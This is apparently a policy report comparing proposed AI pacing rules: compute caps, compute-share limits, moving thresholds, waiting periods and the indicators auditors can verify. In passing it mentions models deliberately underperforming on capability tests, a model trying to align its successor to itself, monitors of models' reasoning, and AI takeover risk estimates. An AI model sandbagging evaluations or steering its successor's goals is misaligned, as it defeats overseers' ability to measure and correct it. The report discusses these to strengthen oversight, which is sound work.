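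Past innovations suggest that many experiments need little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute went into the original experiments for 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine needed a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Barnett calculated that a cap at the level of GPT-2's training compute, or at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

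That conclusion is probably too strong for future research. His figures omit failed experiments and often omit the later work that confirmed an idea at larger scale. They also leave out the private methods of leading companies and the reinforcement learning that has driven much recent progress. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than GPT-2 did. However, researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, for example by abandoning unpromising experiments sooner.

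Barnett's results and the slowdown model are compatible. A cap can leave a company able to test most individual ideas and still reduce how many it can test each year. Efficiency gains under a freeze would therefore probably fall between the two extremes in the tables, and a regulator would need to measure them instead of assuming either extreme.

### Share limits and a growing stock

The amount of compute a share limit allows grows with a developer's stock, because the limit doesn't restrict the total. If a rule leaves 5% of a developer's compute for capabilities research, as in the plan by Lifland and colleagues, and the stock grows 2.2-fold a year, the compute allowed for that research also grows 2.2-fold a year.

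| Time since the rule began | Total stock | Compute allowed for capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 5 |
| 1 year | 220 | 11 |
| 2 years | 484 | 24 |
| 3 years | 1,065 | 53 |
| 4 years | 2,343 | 117 |

After about 3.8 years (ln 20 / ln 2.2), the 5% allowance equals the developer's entire starting stock. If the developer had used half its compute for capabilities research before the rule, it would return to that amount in 2.9 years. If efficiency also tripled each year, it would recover the same *effective* compute in 1.2 years. To hold physical research compute at its starting level of 5, the regulator would have to cut the share to 2.3% after one year, 1% after two and 0.5% after three.

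A fixed share limit therefore cuts research compute once, after which research compute grows as fast as the stock. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate the share a developer needs after a delay. In its scenario, compute grows fourfold a year and a developer normally spends half of it on capabilities research. If the developer starts a year late, it can carry out the same research programme with one-eighth of its compute.

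Even the initial drop slows research less than proportionally, because Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. In his scenario, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed. Cutting the research share from 50% to 7.7% makes research about 2.5 times slower at any given level of AI capability and total compute. That would stretch the period to 45 months if total compute stayed fixed, but it lasts 30 months because the stock of compute keeps growing.

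ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that implies a delay of similar length. Leading US developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. By the same relationship, a tenfold cut in research compute would delay a developer by about 11 months. This is only a rough check, because the estimate compares countries and Gan's model covers a single developer.

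Lifland and colleagues note that a fixed share also causes most of its delay at relatively low capability levels, although slowing down matters most near the end, when AI is more dangerous and could help more with safety research. By Gan's formula, about 11 of the 12 additional months come before the halfway point on his capability scale. The second half takes less than four months, compared with about three at full speed. Lifland and colleagues propose adjusting the shares as auditors measure the models' capabilities. This could correct the timing, but the regulator would then need to measure capability reliably as well as audit compute.

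### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold is a fraction of the largest training run to date. If the fraction is one-tenth and the largest run took 10²⁷ FLOP, the rule covers models that took 10²⁶ FLOP or more. To make this workable, a regulator could reset the threshold at the start of each quarter, based on the largest run known at that time.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. They projected the world's total AI compute, assigned part of it to training, and divided that part among models of different sizes according to patterns from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

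| Threshold | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP (all models by the end of the year) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP (all models by the end of the year) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run (new models that year) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Comparing cumulative totals for the fixed thresholds with a yearly count for the relative threshold exaggerates the contrast. Even counting only new models, the medians imply that in 2028 about 48 would be above 10²⁵ FLOP and 34 above 10²⁶, compared with 15 near the frontier. A regulator with a fixed threshold would need more staff each year or have to examine each model less closely.

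The actual counts from 2020 to 2023 fell within the forecasts' 90% ranges. Kumar and Manning consider this strong support, but they had used data from the same years to build the model, so the test isn't independent. Their database also leaves out some less prominent models, which makes the median forecasts for fixed thresholds more likely to be too low. The main result for relative thresholds is more robust, because it follows from the assumption that developers will keep dividing training compute between large and small models in roughly the same way.

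A relative threshold keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but it doesn't cap capability. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a training run at the threshold today would be below it a year later. In the original example, the most capable model below the threshold after three years has 3,375 times as much effective compute as the most capable one below it today. Kumar and Manning say that the choice between thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of training compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold makes sense if the main danger is new, poorly understood capabilities. It makes much less sense if the danger is help with biological weapons, since a model that can provide such help doesn't become harmless when a better one appears.

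*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the opposite adjustment. It argues that regulators should be able to revise a threshold quickly, using capability tests to calibrate it, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. In the example, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years to keep covering the same level of capability, but rise to 1.25 × 10²⁸ to keep covering the same part of the frontier, so no single threshold can do both.

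A relative threshold also makes one company's obligations depend on another's decisions. If one developer trained a model ten times as large as any before it, the threshold would rise tenfold and exempt many of its competitors. If developers kept their largest runs secret, the threshold would be too low, and the regulator would spend time on models further from the frontier than it thought.

### Unused compute and the end of a cap

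If a rule restricts training but companies keep installing chips, they build up computing capacity that they can't use for larger training runs. Researchers call this a compute overhang. When the rule ends, developers could use this capacity at once. The increase in training compute would depend on the rule and on how fast computing capacity grew while it was in force. Here are the possible increases if the three rules from the original example ended after three years.

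| Rule | If hardware grew fivefold a year | If hardware grew 2.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute may not grow | 125-fold | 10.6-fold |
| Compute may double each year | 16-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Effective compute may quadruple each year | 53-fold | 4.5-fold |

The table assumes that developers return to using the same fraction of their hardware for training as before. The jump would take months, since developers would have to test their methods at the new scale and then finish the training run. It would still be much larger than any single step they had taken under the rule, so evaluators would have little experience with similar models.

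In Gan's scenario, this could undo much of a pause. If a developer stops capabilities research for 12 months at the start and then resumes with its usual research share, the additional compute lets it do 18 months of work in about 11. By his formula, the final milestone arrives only about five months late.

A pause can reduce overall risk even if progress is faster afterwards. Gan estimates that the early pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to about 70%, even if safety research achieved nothing, because people would spend less time exposed to each dangerous generation of AI. A pause that began after about month 13 would increase the risk because a more dangerous model would remain in use during the pause. Both results assume that moving from one capability level to the next is equally risky at any speed. If faster progress makes each step more dangerous, the added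 risk after a pause could outweigh the benefit. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project has warned of a very fast acceleration after an international agreement ends.

The overhang can also weaken an agreement while it is still in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that pause together, one six months behind the other. The follower would need 12 months of secret development to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months by month 24, because its compute keeps growing while the leader's models stay the same. The leader therefore has less time to detect a violation and respond, so both countries need more intensive monitoring. With Gan's assumed costs, monitoring stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. These dates depend heavily on invented payoffs, but the shrinking response time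 follows from compute growth alone.

The strongest reason to doubt a large overhang is that a cap could also slow chip production. If investors expand capacity in stages, as Epoch AI argues, a cap that delayed more capable, more profitable models would give them less reason to pay for the next stage. If the stock of chips grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold, for instance, developers would have 3.4 times as much hardware after three years instead of 10.6 times. They couldn't quickly make up the difference when the cap ended, because new chip factories take years to build.

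This effect would take time to appear because data centres already under construction would still open. A one-year cap might barely reduce the overhang, while a five-year cap could reduce it a great deal. The effect also depends on how much companies can earn from existing models. A cap on training runs would still let them serve more customers, and high demand could keep chip orders growing.

A share limit could even encourage companies to buy more chips. Gan points out that a developer whose research share is restricted could invest in more compute to restore its speed. Under a 5% limit, it would need 20 new chips to add one chip's worth of capabilities research. This would be a very expensive way to do research if the other 19 sat idle, but the developer could use most of them to earn money from customers.

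## Which indicators the rules and proposals use

The compute thresholds in current law trigger duties but don't cap the size of a model. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would set limits. They differ in what they limit, from the operations in one training run to the number of days before a new model may help build its successor.

### Caps on compute

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposed two caps on compute. No company could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP or run one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is about the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. The second cap is there because a company could make a modest model much more powerful by running it very fast, which a training cap would not prevent. Aguirre wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy,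 generality and intelligence, while still allowing narrower tools.

GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is already close to the first cap. But if efficiency triples annually, a run at the cap in three years would match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP today. Aguirre's plan partly addresses this with legal liability and safety requirements that depend on what a system can do, so they would apply to a dangerous model even below the cap.

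In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and less than the estimated training compute of GPT-3.5. Owners would have to register any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and let inspectors monitor it.

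The registration limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training compute. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a cluster just small enough to avoid registration would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If better methods tripled training efficiency each year, then after three years the same cluster could match the results of such a run in under ten weeks.

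MIRI's main answer is to restrict research that produces better methods. Its draft agreement prohibits work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, found in a study of past innovations that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress much.

A research ban is much harder to enforce than a cap on chips, because inspectors can count chips, but a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard and test it on a few unregistered machines. Even an imperfect ban could help, though. If it slowed efficiency growth from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the small cluster would take about eight years instead of three to become that dangerous.

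### Shares of a company's compute

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, would restrict how companies divide their compute. Under their August 2026 plan, a frontier company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. The company could keep earning money from most of its chips, and safety research would get much more compute than it does now.

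A 100% minimum for customers would amount to a pause. Lifland and colleagues suggest this as a stopgap because the government could impose it with almost no preparation. Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause by generating training data, and their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

The proposal requires publication because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies may keep their best production code out of safety experiments to prevent leaks, which would make the experiments less relevant. Lifland and colleagues would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it once the publication rules worked.

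A company could also get around the customer minimum by having an outside firm use its model to produce training data, then buying the data back. Lifland and colleagues would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. Auditors with extensive internal access would check that compute listed as customer service was actually used to serve customers, and harsh penalties would make whistleblowers' reports more consequential.

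Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a constant compute share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. It also does little to make a company choose safer methods. A company that catches a model trying to align its successor to itself should withdraw that model, but a compute share only slows the company's research.

They would therefore prefer to limit risk directly, once the government has had time to prepare. Several independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would cap the weighted average of the estimates. In their example, the dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed, and regulation reduces the total risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. They translate the 40% into an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three frontier companies.

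If the companies' risks are independent, three companies that each have a 1% risk a month reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. But the rules are supposed to make the dangerous period longer. If it lasted 30 months, each company's monthly limit would have to fall to about 0.6% to keep the combined risk at 40%. Even that is far higher than other industries accept. US aviation regulators, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

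Nobody can check such estimates against a record of past AI takeovers. Companies would press the assessors for low figures, and a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend starting with compute shares, which apply equally to every company and make cheating easier to prove.

### Capability thresholds and matching safeguards

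By December 2024, well before the pacing debate, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published if-then commitments, which promise certain safeguards if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) noted that the companies had given little explanation of how they chose these capabilities. He suggested pairing each capability with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a biological weapon. Developers could then design tests that are easier to run, such that a model that failed them would almost certainly fail the limit eval.

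Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require something similar. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines five principles for legislation on frontier AI. According to the technology news site Diario TI, he prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. Regulators would block the training or deployment of a model that passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency such as CAISSI, a US government body that tests AI models, would set the thresholds. Amodei doesn't suggest values for them.

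A good argument for this approach is that some of Anthropic's own models advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The preference isn't obviously self-serving, since a cap on training compute would probably hurt OpenAI more if the estimate of Astra's compute is right.

OpenAI also wants capability thresholds, but it has suggested a measure for them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" eight days before Amodei's essay. One of his reasons is that perplexity tracks a model's general intelligence whether people or AI systems did the research, so a regulator wouldn't have to work out how much of a company's research was automated.

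Pachocki proposes that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Diario TI attributes to company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, adds that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor a model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. Perplexity would thus help determine when developers have to stop, and monitorability would help determine when they may continue.

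Nobody at OpenAI has given a number for the first limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the milestone, the way to measure it and the body that would verify it are also undecided. OpenAI also wants evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Perplexity is of little use for this because it ranks models against each other, not against people.

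Anthropic and OpenAI differ most on who should enforce the thresholds. Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. OpenAI's plan relies on standards that companies agree among themselves, and Diario TI notes that the plan gives the government no specific role. Even voluntary coordination may need the government's help. In September Amodei called such coordination "legally challenging" and asked for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss it, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

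A threshold doesn't restrain anyone until it has a number, and agreeing on one will be difficult. Comparing models by perplexity could mislead from the start. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, so uncorrected perplexity would make them look closer to any limit than they are. Reporting bits per byte would remove that particular error.

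Some critics think thresholds that companies can eventually pass are the wrong goal. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would also need an indicator, because someone would have to decide which systems are too powerful for people to control.

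### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposals also include a limit measured in days. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. It would also give human researchers time to study the new model, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News.

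Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version on itself. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer one, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier.

The length of the wait determines how far the models that help with research lag behind the frontier. The approximate lag below assumes that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 15 points a year. For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

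| Version | Wait | Lag in index points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | 0.6 |
| Amodei's proposal, lower end | 60 days | 2.5 |
| Amodei's proposal, upper end | 90 days | 3.7 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 9 months | 11 |

A lag of 2.5 points is small, so a 60-day wait may have little effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because companies kept doing research with the previous AI model, which was nearly as good. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two". At the 60-day rate of about 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, gaining one year would require a wait of nearly six months. It could require a longer one, since the 14-day wait produced more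 delay per day than the 60-day wait.

The statistician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day trial hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Even if each wait delayed the next model by the full 14 days, the six waits would add only 84 days.

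Amodei calls the trial an experiment and a first small step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that he wrote in the same essay that Anthropic may lengthen it, and argued that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. That is a reasonable defence of a trial, but it doesn't address the calculation about the 60-day version he wants in law.

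The nine-month version has some advantages besides its length. It allows faster progress than fixed compute shares while models are weak and slower progress when they are strong, which is when Lifland and colleagues most want extra time. It also imposes little burden if AI turns out to contribute little to AI research, so people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to oppose it. And companies would probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, which reverses the current order.

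Any waiting period needs a definition of when training ends. Developers now keep improving a model for months through reinforcement learning, so a company could declare training complete early and continue improving the model during the waiting period. Under Amodei's version, it could also improve the model in many small steps, none of which produces a "significantly more capable" model. A law would have to restart the waiting period when a model's capabilities had improved by a certain amount, which brings back the problem of measuring capability.

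### Thresholds for automated research

Fist and Khan, at the Institute for Progress, worry that automated research will outpace oversight. This concern suggests a threshold on automated research itself. Regulators would step in once AI did a certain share of AI research or sped it up by a certain amount, however much compute the company used.

OpenAI has had a rule of this kind since April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "High" threshold for AI that gives each researcher the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, and a "Critical" threshold for fully automated AI research. One sign of reaching the Critical threshold would be that, for several months, models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Diario TI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached the High threshold.

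The share of research that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds research up. If Claude instantly completed the 26% of AI research that Anthropic estimates it leads, and changed nothing else, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). But METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. These figures may be compatible, because Claude also assists with most of the remaining work, but a limit based on AI's share of research would have quite different effects from one based on the speedup.

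Outsiders can't readily measure either figure. They can count chips through sales records, power use and satellite images, but the rate of self-improvement depends on internal models, experiments and staff time. Infobae reports that Amodei compares his speed limit to the SALT treaties, in which the US and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles, and describes the limit as only just possible. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but satellite images can't show whether a person or a model designed an experiment.

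The evidence available to outsiders already differs from the evidence inside one company. Fist and Khan saw no recent acceleration in the Epoch index as of August 2026, whereas METR, with access to Anthropic's internal information, found a near doubling. The findings may differ because of their dates, or because METR looked at one company instead of the whole frontier. Outsiders can't resolve the difference because Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence for commercial reasons.

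Outsiders can't check Anthropic's waiting period either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides when training has ended and which work counts as safety research. It adds that outsiders can't verify the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model, because they never saw the original schedule. The article accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic also disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

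Amodei answers this kind of objection by proposing to put independent evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has begun to do this with METR. Evaluators could compare the date a model finished training with logs of who used it and for what. However, Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping a separate policy. A company could likewise report one set of figures on automated research to the regulator and rely on another internally.

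### How the indicators compare

| Indicator | When someone can read it | Who can verify it | What efficiency gains do | How it fails if gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in a cluster | Before training | Inspectors, chip suppliers and cloud companies | Let the same cluster build more capable models | Owners hide chips or spread them over small sites |
| Training compute | As a forecast before training | Auditors, or the cloud company if the developer rents | Let more capable models fit under the cap | Developers shift work to experiments, distillation or longer reasoning |
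| Compute shares | Throughout the year | Auditors inside the company | Make the capabilities share more productive | Companies relabel capabilities research as safety work or customer service |
| Capability tests | On partly trained or finished models | Outside testers with access to internal models | Raise the score, so they count against the limit | Models deliberately underperform |
| Log-perplexity | Throughout pretraining | Testers with the base model and a secret text | Count against the limit only if they improve pretraining | Developers improve the model after pretraining instead |
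| Waiting period | When training ends | Auditors with training and usage logs | Widen the lag that a given wait creates, if they speed up progress | Companies misdate the end of training |
| AI's part in research | While the research is under way | Auditors inside the company | Show up only if AI produced them | Staff take credit for the model's work |
| Assessed risk | Before the period it covers | Several independent assessors | Raise the estimate if assessors learn of them | Companies withhold evidence or press for low estimates |

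Outsiders can verify chips and training compute better than other indicators, but these two miss efficiency gains. Capability tests catch those gains, but they depend on access that companies control. A regulator could train its auditors to get better access, but they still couldn't test a model before it exists.

A company that hides chips still has to buy, house and power them, which leaves traces with suppliers and electricity companies. If it calls a capabilities experiment safety research, the only evidence may be a description in its own files. A share limit therefore depends more on staff being honest than a hardware limit does, although many employees at frontier companies support pacing and might report a violation.

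### How rules change with efficiency

Any limit on compute needs regular revision as methods improve, and the EU's AI Act provides for this. It requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this without a new law, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. If efficiency triples each year, it improves about 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six, so the procedure is fast enough to be useful. But the Commission would first have to prepare the act and decide whether to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities or raise it to keep covering only the frontier.

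California's process is slower. From 2027 its Department of Technology must review each year whether the definitions in SB 53, including the 10²⁶ threshold, still fit the technology. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both considerations favour compute over capability tests. The department can only make recommendations, so any change requires a new law. If legislators acted on the first review during 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then efficiency might have risen threefold or tenfold since the review.

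Lifland and colleagues propose the quicker method of measuring capabilities and using the results to adjust the compute shares, but they don't give a formula. As an illustration, suppose a company has one million H100-equivalents subject to the proposal's 70% and 25% minimums, and a regulator allows its best model to gain two points a quarter on the Epoch index, about the pace before April 2024.

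The company may use 5% of its compute for capabilities research. Lifland and colleagues assume that published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% would, so in effect capabilities research gets the equivalent of 100,000 H100s.

1. Auditors test the company's models, including unreleased ones, and find a gain of 2.5 points over the quarter.
2. To return to 2 points, research has to slow to 2 / 2.5, or 0.8 of its current pace.
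3. On Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute, the compute behind capabilities must fall to 0.8², or 0.64 of its current level, which is 64,000 H100-equivalents.
4. Meanwhile, the company's stock has grown to about 1,218,000, at a rate of 2.2-fold a year. The 64,000 are now 5.3% of the total.
5. Published safety research already contributes the equivalent of 5%, so the regulator cuts the direct allowance for capabilities research from 5% to about 0.3%.

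A modest overshoot has nearly ended the company's direct work on capabilities. If safety research had no such side effect, the same steps would cut the allowance only to 2.6%. The side effect also limits how long the method can work. One quarter later, 64,000 H100-equivalents would be 4.3% of the company's stock, less than safety research alone contributes. The regulator would then have to reduce the safety minimum, which it would not want to do, or limit the company's total compute.

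This method spares the regulator from having to estimate algorithmic efficiency. If better methods or AI researchers speed up progress, the next capability reading rises and the compute allowance falls. An error in the assumption about the square root would also do no lasting damage, since later readings would correct for it.

But the readings would have to be much more precise than they are now. The overshoot in the example is half a point, whereas Epoch AI's published range for GPT-4 extends about four or five points either side, so the regulator could easily cut a company's research because of noise. A company could also make its models underperform just before a test. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on AI research tasks and having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of it.

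A regulator could reduce the noise by averaging readings over a year and across several models, and by ignoring small overshoots. But it would then react more slowly. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, the frontier could move almost twice as far as the rule allowed before the first correction.
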